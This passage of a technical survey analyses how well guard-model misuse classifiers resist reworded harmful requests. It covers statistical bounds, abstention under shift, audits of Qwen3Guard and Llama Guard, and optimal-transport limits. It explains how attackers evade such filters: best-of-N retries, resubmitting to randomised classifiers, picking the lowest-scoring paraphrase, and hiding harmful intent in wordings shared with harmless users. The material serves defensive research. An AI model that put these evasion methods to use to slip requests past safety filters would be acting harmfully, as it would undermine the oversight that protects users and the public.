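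The reviewers' workload depends on how much of the batch the attacker replaced. If it was 3%, the row for ε = 1% limits review to at most 7.2% of the batch, or 72,000 requests. But that row also allows up to 10,000 errors, and a bound on overall error is a weak limit on misses when harmful requests are rare. If 1 request in 1,000 is harmful, guaranteeing a miss rate of at most 10% requires ε = 0.01%, and the table gives no guarantee at that level. The theorem is therefore more useful against large numbers of attacks than against rare misuse.

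Goldwasser and colleagues tested the idea on handwritten letters. In one test, they found a misclassified image of each of eight letters and made 3,000 copies of each image, slightly changing one pixel in each copy. The copies made up half the test batch. SelectiveNet, an existing classifier that abstains but does not use the test batch to decide when, had an error rate of 76.78%. When capital letters replaced the copies, its error rate was 0.81%. A simple alternative was to train a second model to distinguish the training images from the test batch, and abstain on images that clearly came from the batch. With a suitable threshold, this kept errors and unnecessary abstentions low in both tests.

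The guarantee weakens if even the best classifier in the class makes a few errors. If that classifier has an error rate of η on both old and new traffic, no learner can guarantee that its own error and abstention rates will both stay below √(η/8), which is 5% when η = 2%.

The filter also needs a batch of inputs before it can run. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest running the method after the fact, perhaps once a day, to flag items for inspection. A misuse classifier that worked this way would find some harmful requests only after the AI system had answered them. Goldwasser and colleagues also warn that the method can abstain more often for groups missing from the training data. For a misuse classifier, those might be people who write in an uncommon dialect.

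### Rejecting a whole batch

A simpler response to unfamiliar traffic is to test the batch as a whole. The tester either rejects the batch or returns a classifier with error at most ε on it, and it must accept when the batch comes from the training distribution. In *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*, Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026) prove that any efficient method for testing whole batches yields an efficient method for abstaining on single requests, and vice versa, if both have to work for every distribution.

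A tester that rejects a batch of m requests has detected a difference between old and new traffic, so it can tell a single new request from an old one with an advantage over chance of order 1/m. The proof combines many such weak signals to divide the space of requests into regions. The filter uses the classifier returned by the tester in regions where the tester accepts, and abstains where new requests vastly outnumber old ones. In regions with hardly any new requests, the choice of label makes little difference.

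The equivalence also implies that, for halfspaces, both tasks are computationally at least as hard as learning DNF formulas (lists of alternatives, each of which requires several conditions to hold). Nobody has found an efficient algorithm for learning these formulas. Rejectron avoids this difficulty by assuming exact ERM, which is itself intractable for many simple classes. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) instead fits a polynomial to the training labels, then uses unlabelled old and new examples to decide where to abstain. Its error bound includes a multiple of the training error, so a poor fit weakens the guarantee.

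Klivans and colleagues avoid this problem in another way for halfspaces, by letting the learner request labels for points it chooses before it sees the batch. This would be difficult to use with a classifier that reads embeddings, because the learner may choose a point that matches no text, which a human annotator cannot judge. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) concludes from earlier hardness results that a guarantee against arbitrary shifts must either assume some structure or allow abstention.

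### Requests that arrive one at a time

Most misuse classifiers have to answer each request immediately. *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* (Edelman and Goel, 2026) studies this setting with a stream of T requests. Ordinary requests come from a single distribution, and an attacker can insert others at any point. The classifier predicts a label or abstains, then learns the correct label, but it never learns whether the attacker inserted the request. Every wrong prediction counts against it, while an abstention counts only if the request was ordinary. The correct labels must follow some rule in the class.

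If the filter knows the distribution of ordinary requests, it can do remarkably well. Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections*, prove that for any β > 0 it can keep its mistakes to at most

d × ln(1 + β) / ln(4/3)

while abstaining on at most 2T/β ordinary requests on average. With d = 10, a million requests and β = T, that means at most 480 mistakes and 2 unnecessary abstentions, however many requests the attacker inserts.

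In practice, the defender does not know this distribution, and Edelman and Goel show that the total number of errors can then be of order √T even when d = 1. In their example, the stream has about √T blocks, and only one contains ordinary requests. The attacker's blocks look just as plausible. Almost every request in a block has the same label, but an exception turns up with probability about 1/√T. Until the filter has seen the exception, each prediction has about that probability of being wrong. Abstaining is an error if the current block is the ordinary one, which also has probability about 1/√T. Over T requests, these risks add up to about √T errors.

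*Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (Yu and Blanchard, 2026) gave the first guarantee for all classes with finite d when the distribution is unknown, with errors growing roughly like T^(3/4). Blanchard and colleagues then found the best possible trade-off. For any 0 ≤ α < 1, a filter can limit mistakes to the order of T^α and unnecessary abstentions to the order of d × T^(1−α). With a million requests, d = 10 and α = 1/2, this is about 1,000 mistakes and 10,000 abstentions, ignoring constants.

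These two results assume that the attacker decides in advance what to insert and when. The ordinary requests only have to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of arrival is equally likely. The guarantees are much weaker against an attacker who reacts to the filter, for example by rewording a request after each refusal. For linear classifiers with p coordinates, the bound on mistakes has an additional term of order p⁵ × log⁵ T. With 768 coordinates, p⁵ alone is about 2.7 × 10¹⁴, so the bound is useless for a stream of a million requests, where there can be at most a million mistakes.

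Missing labels are another obstacle. Blanchard and colleagues also cover filters that learn the correct label only when they make a prediction. Human reviewers, by contrast, label the requests on which the filter abstained, but may never label a harmful request that it passed.

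## When rewordings are searched for, repeated or chosen with the request

The guarantees for a stream of requests became much weaker once the attacker could react to the filter. The way the attacker arrives at a wording also matters when the classifier no longer changes. A paraphrase may come from a random draw or from a rule fixed before training. An attacker who knows the classifier can pick a wording that it gets wrong, and one who doesn't can watch which requests get through and adjust, or just keep trying. These methods affect bounds on average error very differently from bounds on robust error.

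### What a worst-case bound already covers

The average error of a classifier h over random paraphrases is

P[ h(z) ≠ y ], where z is a random draw from U(x)

When requests are reworded at random, the classifier's error is ordinary error on a different distribution, so the ordinary sample sizes apply as long as the developer rewords the training requests in the same random way. The same is true when a fixed rule gives each request one particular rewording, such as a version in formal English, and the developer applies that rule to the training requests.

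The rule must not depend on the trained classifier, though. An attacker who can see the classifier may choose a different kind of wording for each request. If each request has k equally likely wordings, the average error then gives only a crude limit:

robust error ≤ k × average error

With 50 paraphrases per request and an average error of 0.02%, robust error is at most 1%. With the 147,351 wordings in the synonym example, even an average error of one in a million allows a robust error of almost 15%.

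A bound on robust error needs no such conversion, because robust error already counts a request as an error if the classifier misclassifies even one allowed wording. It doesn't matter whether the attacker finds that wording by luck, from inside knowledge or after 10,000 refusals. Feedback affects only how soon the attacker finds it. If a deterministic classifier blocks everything in U(x), it also blocks every sequence of wordings from U(x).

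### A hundred tries at one percent

Suppose a classifier passes 1% of random paraphrases of harmful requests. If every request has the same 1% chance on each independent try, a user who makes 100 tries succeeds with probability

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

Now suppose that a second classifier lets 1% of requests pass in every wording and never lets the rest pass. A hundred tries then succeed for 1% of requests, the same share as a single try. Both classifiers have an average error of 1%, so a developer who knows only that number cannot distinguish them. The second classifier's robust error is also 1%. The first's is 100% if each request has thousands of wordings and 1% of them pass.

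Real systems fall somewhere in between. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) examined records of repeated attempts to get language models to comply with 159 harmful prompts. If a prompt's success rate on one attempt is p, the chance that all N attempts fail is (1 − p)^N, which shrinks exponentially as N grows. For most models, the average chance of failure across prompts shrank much more slowly, because a few prompts had a very small p and took many attempts to succeed.

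Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, describe the spread of p with a Beta distribution, which has two parameters, α and β, and a mean of α/(α + β). The expected share of requests that resist N tries is then

Γ(α + β) Γ(β + N) / ( Γ(β) Γ(α + β + N) )

where Γ is the gamma function, an extension of the factorial to fractions. For large N this shrinks like N^(−α). The next table applies the formula to two distributions with a mean of 1% and sets them beside the two extreme cases.

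| How the 1% is spread over requests | Success after 1 try | After 100 tries | After 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every request passes 1% of the time | 1% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| Beta with α = 1, β = 99 | 1% | 50% | 91% |
| Beta with α = 0.1, β = 9.9 | 1% | 22% | 37% |
| 1% of requests always pass, the rest never | 1% | 1% | 1% |

Rankings can also change with the number of tries. In one of Feng and colleagues' tests, the attack method with the lower success rate on a single try had overtaken its rival by 15 tries. Their recommended way to extrapolate starts from the success rate S after n tries and estimates the rate after N tries as

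1 − (1 − S) × (n/N)^α

For the third row of the table, this uses the result after 100 tries to predict 37.8% after 1,000, and the exact figure is 37.3%. On real data, the average error of such predictions was 1.66 percentage points according to the paper's abstract and 1.25 according to its introduction, compared with 12.04 for a simpler baseline. These experiments measured harmful answers from language models, not verdicts from misuse classifiers. Feng and colleagues also warn that α and β are fitted to one set of prompts and may change with another.

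Testing each request separately still leaves its pass rate uncertain. If we test 100 random paraphrases of a request and the classifier blocks them all, the 95% upper confidence limit on the pass rate is 2.95%. At that rate, a user who tried another 100 would have a 95% chance of getting at least one through.

A stable average can hide large changes in individual verdicts, as *Say It Another Way* notes about its own significance tests. Suppose a filter misses 10% of harmful requests in their base wording and 10% in a formal paraphrase. If it misses the same requests both times, trying the second wording doesn't help the user. If it misses entirely different requests, a user who can try both wordings gets 20% of requests past the filter.

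If each try is a random draw from U(x), the chance of success in N tries is at most N times the average error, however p is spread. At an average error of 0.01%, 100 tries succeed for at most 1% of requests. At an average error of 1%, the limit for 100 tries is 100%. The limit does not apply once the user starts choosing wordings based on earlier refusals, because the tries no longer follow the distribution the developer tested.

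### Classifiers with random verdicts

Worst-case bounds rule out the effect of retries only if the classifier always gives the same verdict on the same wording. A guard model that samples its output, or a smoothed classifier that draws new noise for every request, may block a wording on one request and pass it on the next.

Repeated submissions can remove almost all the advantage of the even mixture of two classifiers, which halved the robust loss in an earlier example. If the system picks a classifier afresh for every submission, a user who sends the same wording five times gets through at least once with probability 1 − (1/2)⁵, or about 97%.

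Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, call this the "nag factor", after research on children who ask for something until their parents give in. If a randomised classifier is right on an input with probability p, it is right N times in a row with probability p^N. A version with a fixed random seed is either always right or always wrong on a given input. Averaged over inputs, the two have the same accuracy on a single try, but only the randomised version's accuracy falls with repeated attempts. In tests of randomised smoothing on small photographs, fresh noise gave lower accuracy under repeated attempts than fixed noise in every setting, including the original method's 100 noisy copies per image.

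Resubmitting the same text can defeat a smoothed classifier despite its certificate. The certificate applies to the most probable verdict over all possible noise, which is a deterministic rule, as *On the robustness of randomized classifiers to adversarial examples* (2021) points out, but a running system only estimates that verdict from a sample. In the earlier example with hidden tokens, the certificate guaranteed that at least 50.9% of noisy copies would be flagged after three changes, against a threshold of 50%. If the true share is exactly 50.9% and the system draws 1,000 fresh copies for each submission, the sampled share fails to exceed the threshold about 30% of the time. The probability that at least one of ten submissions gets through is then 97%.

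A wider margin fixes this. If the true share exceeds the threshold by m, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance of a wrong verdict from n copies to e^(−2nm²). With m = 10% and n = 1,000, the chance that any of a million resubmissions succeeds is at most 0.2%. The wider margin requires a lower threshold, 40.9% in this example, so the system can block more harmless requests.

Fixing the seed also stops identical resubmissions, but a user can still search for a wording that the fixed noise happens to treat kindly. Protection against all k wordings of a request at once, with probability 1 − δ over the choice of seed, takes

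n ≥ ln(k/δ) / (2m²)

copies. For δ = 1% and m = 10%, that is 825 copies for the 147,351 synonym wordings and about 2,200 for the 1.4 × 10¹⁷ ways to replace exactly three words of a 20-word request. The number of wordings again enters only through its logarithm.

Lucas and colleagues recommend deterministic defences partly because evaluators can test them more easily. In their results, however, one of three image defences kept only 67% accuracy under a strong search attack when it used a single fixed noise pattern, compared with 88% for the random original. Alternating between three patterns restored accuracy to 88%.

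### Choosing the request as well as the wording

Robust error takes the worst case over wordings but averages over base requests, so an attacker who can choose the base request can do better than the average. Suppose the robust miss rate is 1%, so that 99% of harmful requests have no allowed wording that passes. An attacker who wants one specific thing would seem to have a 1% chance that any wording will work. An attacker who would accept any of 50 different fraud schemes has a 39% chance that at least one can get through, if the failures are independent. An attacker who knows which requests make up the failing 1% succeeds every time.

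A bound on robust error covers all retries of a single request but not a change of request. An attacker's chance of succeeding at least once can therefore still rise with the number of different requests tried.

A partial guarantee survives if misuse doesn't stray too far from the requests in the test. Let C be the largest factor by which any group of requests is more common among real attackers than in the test distribution. Then

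robust error on attackers' requests ≤ C × robust error on test requests

With a robust miss rate of 0.3% and C = 20, the limit is 6%. A C of 20 is optimistic for free text, because a person who always submits the same request gives it a probability of 1, while its probability in the test distribution may be 10⁻³⁰.

A learner that keeps updating can tolerate much larger values of C. Online learning theorists write σ for 1/C and call an attacker restricted in this way σ-smooth. An unrestricted attacker can force an unlimited number of mistakes even when the class contains only score thresholds, as in the Littlestone game. In *Smoothed Online Learning is as Easy as Statistical Learning* (2022), such an attacker chooses each label by tossing a coin, so the learner makes an expected T/2 mistakes in T requests.

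For σ-smooth attackers, a finite d is enough. *Smoothed Online Classification can be Harder than Batch Classification* (2024) cites a bound on excess mistakes that grows like √(dT), apart from a logarithmic factor in T/σ. The lower bound in *Smoothed Analysis with Adaptive Adversaries* (2021) is of order

√( dT × log(1/(σd)) )

With d = 10 and a million requests, this is about 4,800 mistakes for σ = 1% and 10,700 for σ = 10⁻⁶. Lowering σ by a factor of 10,000 roughly doubles the number of mistakes, while the limit for a fixed classifier gets 10,000 times worse.

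This result requires the learner to find out the right label after every request, which a misuse filter usually doesn't. The learner must also know the reference distribution from which the attacker's choices may deviate by a factor of C. Without that knowledge, the coin-tossing attacker still counts as σ-smooth for up to 1/σ requests, so with σ = 10⁻⁶ the learner could be wrong half the time for the first million requests. *Distributionally-Constrained Adversaries in Online Learning* (2025) generalises the setting to any list of distributions from which the attacker may draw. A finite d is enough if the list contains a single distribution, but if it contains every distribution, the simplest sufficient condition is a finite Littlestone dimension.

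### Changes over time and requests from the same user

Traffic also shifts without anyone attacking. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference in the probability they give to any set of requests. If old and new traffic are a distance v apart, robust error on the new traffic is at most v higher than on the old. Goldwasser and colleagues use the same inequality to bound how often their filter abstains on new inputs. If traffic moved by half a percentage point a month, always in the same direction, a 1% bound on robust error would rise to 7% after a year. A policy change that reverses the correct verdict on 2% of requests can add another 2 points. Goldwasser and colleagues note that a change in the law could have the same effect.

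If a classifier is retrained on recent logs, its training data will include wordings that attackers have already chosen. *Transductive Robust Learning Guarantees* (2021) covers this case. The attacker rewords both the labelled training requests and a new unlabelled batch, and the learner never sees the originals. The learner looks for a classifier that gives each wording the same label as every base request that could have been reworded into it. The originals then get the right labels too. The result still requires the base requests in both sets to be independent draws from one distribution.

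Independence is doubtful when one person sends many requests. Suppose a developer tests 1,000 harmful requests, 50 from each of 20 users, and finds no failures. If the requests are independent, the 95% upper limit on the robust miss rate is 0.3%. If the classifier fails on either all of a user's requests or none of them, because people stick to one topic and one style, the test amounts to 20 independent trials and the limit is 13.9%. A developer can avoid this problem by taking one request from each of 1,000 users.

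Correlation can also help the defender, because a person who makes 100 attempts accumulates many refusals. If the provider closes an account after five refusals, a user with a 1% chance per attempt gets through with probability 4.9% instead of 63%, at least until they open another account. The false-block rate determines whether honest users can tolerate this rule. At the 4.3% that *HaloGuard 1.0* reports on benchmarks, 43% of honest users would receive five refusals within 100 requests. At 0.38%, the rise in refusals that Anthropic measured on its own traffic, fewer than 1 in 10,000 would. Both estimates treat refusals as independent, which understates the risk for a nurse or a security engineer who asks about the same sensitive subject all day.

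*Adaptive and interpretable two-sample test as a batch-level tool for AI safety* proposes comparing collections of prompts with harmless traffic, because filters that inspect prompts one at a time can miss a search spread over many prompts. This is difficult because the attacker's prompts make up only a small part of the collection.

### Testing guard models with harmless paraphrases

*Auditing LLM Jailbreak Detectors as Hypothesis Tests* (Punjabi, ICML 2026) measured how rewording harmless requests affects false alarms. The audit covered five guard models from five vendors and started from 150 harmless prompts. At their default thresholds, the models rejected between 5% and 92% of the paraphrases. The prompts came from XSTest and OR-Bench-Hard, which test whether filters block harmless requests that look risky, so false-alarm rates on everyday traffic should be lower.

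The audit treats each verdict as a statistical test of the hypothesis that the request is harmless. It compares the harm score of the user's wording with the scores of m paraphrases. If the request is harmless and the m + 1 wordings are exchangeable, the user's wording is equally likely to have any rank by harm score. Its p-value is the share of the m + 1 wordings, itself included, that score at least as high. With m = 19, the smallest possible p-value is 1/20, so a filter that blocks only when the user's wording outscores all 19 paraphrases blocks a harmless request at most 5% of the time, however bad the classifier is. The guarantee holds for each request separately, so it doesn't require requests to come from any particular distribution.

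The group has to be large enough for the target. With nine paraphrases, p-values move in steps of 10%, and a filter that aims for 5% can never block anything. *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a milder case, in which a test at 2.5% is really a test at 2%. Ties are the other complication. *Contagious Fingerprints* (2026), which uses ranks to check which language model wrote a reply, breaks them at random. For harm scores, its formula becomes

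u = ( number scoring higher + V × (number tied + 1) ) / (m + 1)

where V is a random number between 0 and 1. Under exchangeability, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.

Punjabi found that the p-values were far from uniform. The largest gap between their cumulative distribution and the uniform one was 0.13 to 0.28, depending on the classifier. Ranks in an exchangeable group are uniform for any classifier, however accurate, if ties are broken at random, so the gap must come from ties or from a systematic difference between original prompts and paraphrases. Such a difference would be unsurprising, since a paraphrase may drop the alarming word that got the prompt into XSTest. If that is the cause, the exchangeability assumption behind the calibration is only roughly true.

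The calibration replaces the vendor's threshold with one for each prompt, based on paraphrase ranks. It lowered false alarms to between 11% and 23%. On JailbreakBench, a public set of test prompts, detection of harmful requests fell from 36–100% to 10–42%. Four of the five classifiers detected 10–14%, so they flagged harmful prompts about as often as harmless ones. The fifth, Llama Guard 4, detected 42%. Punjabi concludes that Llama Guard 4 has learned to ignore differences in phrasing and that the other four have not.

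Exchangeability is a reasonable assumption for harmless users because they don't look at the harm score before choosing their words. An attacker looks at the score first, or learns something about it from refusals. Suppose a developer sets a threshold that blocks 90% of the random paraphrases of each harmful request. An attacker who writes ten such paraphrases and submits the one with the lowest score gets through with probability 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. The submitted wording always has the lowest score of the ten, so a limit on misses that assumes its rank is uniform no longer applies. The limit on false alarms still holds because it concerns only harmless requests.

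### Guard models on unfamiliar prompts

Other evaluations change the request along with the wording. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten guard models on prompts from public collections and on 145 new ones. All ten did worse on the new prompts. The accuracy of Qwen3Guard-8B, the best model overall, fell from 91.0% to 33.8%, while that of Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B fell by only 6.5 points. Accuracy on the 145 new prompts has a margin of error of about 8 points.

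Part of the drop could be an artefact. Many of the public prompts were harmless, which raises a permissive model's score on that set, whereas 135 of the new prompts were harmful. But this can't explain the result for Qwen3Guard. Even if it had passed every harmless public prompt, it must have caught at least 83% of the harmful public ones to reach 91.0%, and it caught at most 36% of the harmful new ones. (The paper gives a total of 1,445 prompts, but its counts by source add up to 1,545. The 83% minimum holds for either total.) Young suspects that the public prompts had leaked into training data. The new prompts may also have been harder.

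The developers' *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) claims the best results on 8 of 14 public English benchmarks. Its averages use the better score from the model's two modes, strict and loose, on each benchmark, and nobody can choose modes that way for live traffic.

Pinneri and Louizos found that rewording often flipped a guard model's verdict on chatbot responses it had confidently called unsafe, but did so for fewer than 1% of those it had confidently called safe. Rates such as 75.00% and 35.71% suggest that the unsafe groups contained few responses, so the exact figures deserve little weight.

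They then trained each model to give all paraphrases of a response the same score. The flip rate, averaged across confidence levels, fell from 28–51% to 7–25%, and accuracy on a separate benchmark rose slightly for five of the six models. Using the plain mean of the paraphrases' scores as the common score made flips rarer still in most groups, but partly because the models drifted towards calling everything safe, which prevents flips without catching anything unsafe. Results were mixed for paraphrases in styles absent from training, such as legalese and pirate talk. For the larger LLaMA Guard and Granite Guardian models, training reduced flips among responses confidently rated unsafe but raised them among those confidently rated safe, from 6.5% to 10.0% and from 18.9% to 26.9% respectively. None of these tests searched for the worst paraphrase, so the true robust error may be higher.

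The forum report *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* found that several specialised detectors often missed harmful requests written in plain language, with no rewording, and flagged them only when the prompt looked like an attack. Two of the detectors caught none of the plain requests in some of the most dangerous categories.

*Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (2025) reports more encouraging results. It tested filters on 417 distinct harmful prompts, each with a harmless counterpart on the same topic, and found that the filters reliably detected most known attacks. Some advanced attacks got past the filters but were less successful overall. A wording that passes the filter may be so indirect that the model behind it gives no useful answer. The robust miss rate still counts that wording as a failure, so it can overstate how much harm gets through.

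### Choice rules and guarantees

The table assumes that every wording stays inside U(x) and that the classifier doesn't change. It also assumes that the classifier is deterministic, except in the row on resubmission.

| How the attacker chooses | Limit on average error | Limit on robust error |
|---|---|---|
| One random draw from U(x) | Holds | Holds |
| A rule fixed before training | Holds if the training requests went through the same rule | Holds |
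| Knowledge of the classifier | Fails, since robust error can be k times as large | Holds |
| Feedback from earlier tries | Fails for the same reason | Holds |
| N random tries at one request | Grows by a factor of up to N | Holds |
| One wording sent N times to a randomised classifier | Grows by a factor of up to N if the wording is a random draw | Grows by a factor of up to N |
| The easiest of M random base requests | Grows by a factor of up to M for one random wording of each | Grows by a factor of up to M |
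| Base requests at most C times as common as in testing | Grows by a factor of up to C for one random wording | Grows by a factor of up to C |
| Any base request at all | Fails | Fails |
| Traffic or policy that changes over time | Rises by up to the size of the shift | Rises by up to the size of the shift |
| Many related requests from each user | Holds if the test counts users, not requests | Holds if the test counts users, not requests |

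## Ambiguous requests and filters weaker than the model

More training data does not lower the robust error of the best classifier in the class, and in the agnostic case the bounds do not guarantee a lower error than that. This error can be high because the text of a request doesn't determine the correct verdict, or because the filter lacks the computing power to work it out from the text.

### The same words from different people

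Someone who wants to follow a former partner might ask how to track her phone without her knowledge, and a classifier should block that request. The same person can instead ask "How do I find the location of a phone?", as people who have lost their own phone do, and get an equally useful answer.

Suppose that 1,000 of a million requests are harmful, that 200 of those ask how to locate a phone in order to track someone, and that 3,000 people who have lost a phone ask the same question in exactly the same words. A classifier that reads only the text has to treat all 3,200 requests alike. Its robust miss rate is at least 20% if it passes the question, and it turns away 3,000 harmless users if it blocks it. No such classifier has zero robust error here, so the realizable bounds don't apply. The agnostic bound still holds, but a learner with unlimited data could meet it exactly and still either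 pass the 200 harmful requests or block the 3,000 harmless ones. A learner that minimises overall error will pass the question, since 200 mistakes are fewer than 3,000.

An analyst could leave the shared wording out of U(x), which, as before, would preserve meaning better but cover fewer paraphrases. The calculated robust error would fall, but people could still send the question in that wording. Abstaining and referring the request to a human reviewer doesn't resolve the ambiguity either if the reviewer sees only the same text.

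### The limit set by total variation

The size of the overlap gives a limit for every classifier. Let P be the distribution of harmful requests after rewording, Q the distribution of harmless requests, and B the set of texts that a classifier blocks. The miss rate is 1 − P(B) and the false-block rate is Q(B), so

miss rate + false-block rate = 1 − ( P(B) − Q(B) ) ≥ 1 − TV(P, Q)

Here TV is the total variation distance, which P(B) − Q(B) cannot exceed for any set of texts B. The inequality also holds for classifiers with randomised verdicts.

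With a distance of 0.9, the two rates add up to at least 10%. A classifier that blocks 0.5% of harmless requests must therefore miss at least 9.5% of harmful ones, and one that blocks 4.3% must miss at least 5.7%. If both classifiers miss as few as possible, then in a million requests with 1,000 harmful ones, the second catches 38 more harmful requests than the first and blocks about 38,000 more harmless ones.

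A developer can also use the inequality in reverse, to get a minimum distance from a classifier's error rates. The miss rate and false-block rate that *HaloGuard 1.0* reports add up to 13.8%. If we treat its benchmarks as one pool, the distance between their harmful and harmless prompts must be at least 0.862. High error rates wouldn't show that the distance is small, because a better classifier might separate the same prompts.

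The distance depends on how harmful users reword their requests. If they all switch to one question that makes up 2% of harmless traffic, the distance is 0.98, and a developer can stop them by blocking that question, which also turns away 2% of harmless users. To bring the distance down to 0.9, harmful users have to spread out over questions that together make up at least 10% of harmless traffic. To hide well, they therefore have to imitate the variety of harmless requests as well as their wording.

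### The best that rewording can do

To find the limit for the worst rewording, pair every harmful request with a harmless one, using each request once. (For this, take equal numbers of each.) A pair costs 0 if the harmful request can be reworded into the harmless one, and 1 if it can't. Every classifier fails on at least one member of a zero-cost pair, because it either passes the shared wording or blocks it. Therefore

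robust miss rate + false-block rate ≥ 1 − (average cost of the pairs)

The pairing with the lowest average cost gives the strongest limit. If 10 harmful and 10 harmless requests allow two zero-cost pairs, the average cost is 0.8 and the two rates add up to at least 20%.

The lowest average cost is called the optimal transport cost. Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, show that it determines the lowest error any classifier can reach under attack. For a restricted hypothesis class, it gives only a lower bound on that error. They use the result to compare trained image networks with the best possible classifier, which shows how much of the networks' error better training could remove.

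When the two kinds of input are equally common, *Adversarial Risk via Optimal Transport and Optimal Couplings* (2019) gives the lowest robust error as

½ × (1 − cost)

This version lets the attacker alter both kinds of input, so a pair has zero cost if the attacker can move the two inputs to a common point. Without an attacker, the cost is the ordinary total variation distance. When the cost is zero, no classifier does better than chance. *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) extends the idea to general attack models and calls the result adversarial total variation. This form is closest to a rewording set because it doesn't require a distance between texts.

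The same paper points out that the best classifier for unaltered inputs may not be the best one under attack. Suppose harm scores follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, centred on +1 for harmful requests and −1 for harmless ones. A cut-off at 0 misclassifies 16% of requests. If an attacker can move any score by up to 2, that cut-off has a robust error of 84%, whereas a classifier that always gives the same verdict has a robust error of 50%. This is the lowest robust error possible because the transport cost is zero.

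Extra information can reduce the overlap. A provider can treat the question about phones differently if it knows that, ten minutes earlier, the user asked about tracking a former partner. Adding such context never lowers the total variation distance and may raise it considerably.

### Which verdict a new wording deserves

Robust error, as used so far, compares the verdict on each rewording with the correct verdict on the base request. Gourdeau (2023), in *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks*, contrasts this with a definition that uses the correct verdict on the rewording itself. If c(z) is the correct verdict on any text z, the two are

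- base-label error = P[ h(z) ≠ c(x) for some z in U(x) ]
- new-label error = P[ h(z) ≠ c(z) for some z in U(x) ]

A robust classifier can be defined as one that gives every allowed rewording the verdict its base request deserves, or as one that gives each rewording the verdict the rewording itself deserves. Gourdeau calls these constant-in-the-ball and exact-in-the-ball robustness. The two definitions agree if every allowed rewording deserves the same verdict as its base request, but otherwise they can favour very different classifiers.

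Suppose a policy blocks a request only if it has all of three features, each of which appears independently in half of requests. The attacker can add or remove one feature. One request in eight has all three, and three in eight have exactly two. The attacker can change the correct verdict on all of these, so the policy has a base-label error of 50%. A classifier that passes everything has a base-label error of only 12.5%. Under the new-label definition, the policy has zero error, because a request that gains the third feature should be blocked.

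Under the new-label definition, a developer can't calculate the error even on the training sample without knowing the correct verdict on texts outside it. The definition also gives every text a single correct verdict, so it can't reflect the different aims of people who ask the question about finding a phone. If the policy is to answer that question, a classifier that passes it makes no error, although some people will misuse the answer.

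### How many positions the attacker can change

Gourdeau studies new-label error for inputs made of n yes-or-no positions, of which the attacker can change up to ρ. Even with ρ = 1, the only classes learnable for every distribution of inputs are those with a single classifier or with two that disagree on every input.

Suppose every request in traffic has both of two features or neither. One policy blocks requests with the first feature, and another blocks requests with the second. The two policies agree on all the traffic, so no amount of that data can show which is correct. But an attacker who changes one feature produces a text on which the policies disagree, and any classifier must get that text wrong under one of them. Every learner therefore has a new-label error of at least 50% under at least one of the policies.

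That distribution is contrived, so Gourdeau also considers the uniform distribution, where each position is independently "yes" or "no" with equal probability. The policies are monotone conjunctions, which block a request only if certain positions are all "yes". Suppose two policies each require 2ρ positions, with none in common. A random request meets a given policy's requirements with probability 2^(−2ρ), so a modest sample probably contains no request that either policy would block. Yet about half or more of all requests already have "yes" in at least ρ of the positions that a given policy requires, and an attacker can change the rest to "yes".

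Gourdeau proves that for any κ below 2, a sample of size 2^(κρ) is too small once ρ and n are large enough. The next table uses κ = 1.7, for which a ρ of 6 or more is large enough. At these sample sizes, every learner has an average new-label error above 10% for some policy.

| Positions changed, ρ | Chance that a random request meets one policy | Sample size that is too small |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 in 4,096 | 1,176 |
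| 10 | 1 in about a million | 131,072 |
| 20 | 1 in about a trillion | 17 billion |
| 30 | 1 in 10¹⁸ | 2 × 10¹⁵ |

The threshold for the number of changes, ρ, is proportional to log n. If ρ = log₂ n, which is about 10 when n = 1,000, then 2^(2ρ) is n², which is still polynomial. If ρ grows faster than log n, no polynomial sample size is enough under the uniform distribution. If ρ grows no faster than log n, Gourdeau proves that a polynomial sample is enough for monotone conjunctions, provided that inputs differing in one position have similar probabilities. A learner can identify a short conjunction exactly from such a sample. A long conjunction depends on so many positions that an attacker with about log n changes can rarely make it true.

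The lower bound also holds for linear classifiers and decision lists, because both can express conjunctions. It doesn't apply directly to prompts, which are not strings of independent coin tosses. Still, a paraphrase of a 1,000-word prompt can change hundreds of words, far more than the logarithm of its length.

Gourdeau shows that the exponential growth remains even when a learner can request labels for more wordings near the training requests. Learning conjunctions under the uniform distribution still takes at least on the order of 2^ρ such labels. An attack oracle helps if it searches as far as the attacker can and returns a text whose own correct label differs from the one the classifier gives it. If its search stops even one position short, learning conjunctions for every distribution is again impossible.

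### Why the two sets of results agree

These results are compatible with the 2026 bagging theorems, which need only about d/ε requests for any rewording set in the realizable case, because those theorems concern base-label error. Under that definition, a training request's label applies to all its rewordings, so one label gives the learner the required verdict on every text in U(x). Under the new-label definition, the label gives the correct verdict only on the base request.

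The base-label definition can make learning easier by rewarding a different classifier. Take a policy that requires 20 positions, an attacker who can change 10, and the uniform distribution:

| Classifier | Base-label error | New-label error |
|---|---|---|
| The correct policy | 59% | 0% |
| Pass everything | 0.0001% | 59% |

A learner that minimises base-label error needs little data to learn that passing nearly every request gives a low error. To get a low new-label error, it would have to learn which 20 positions matter, and random requests almost never contain all of them.

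### When the filter computes less than the model

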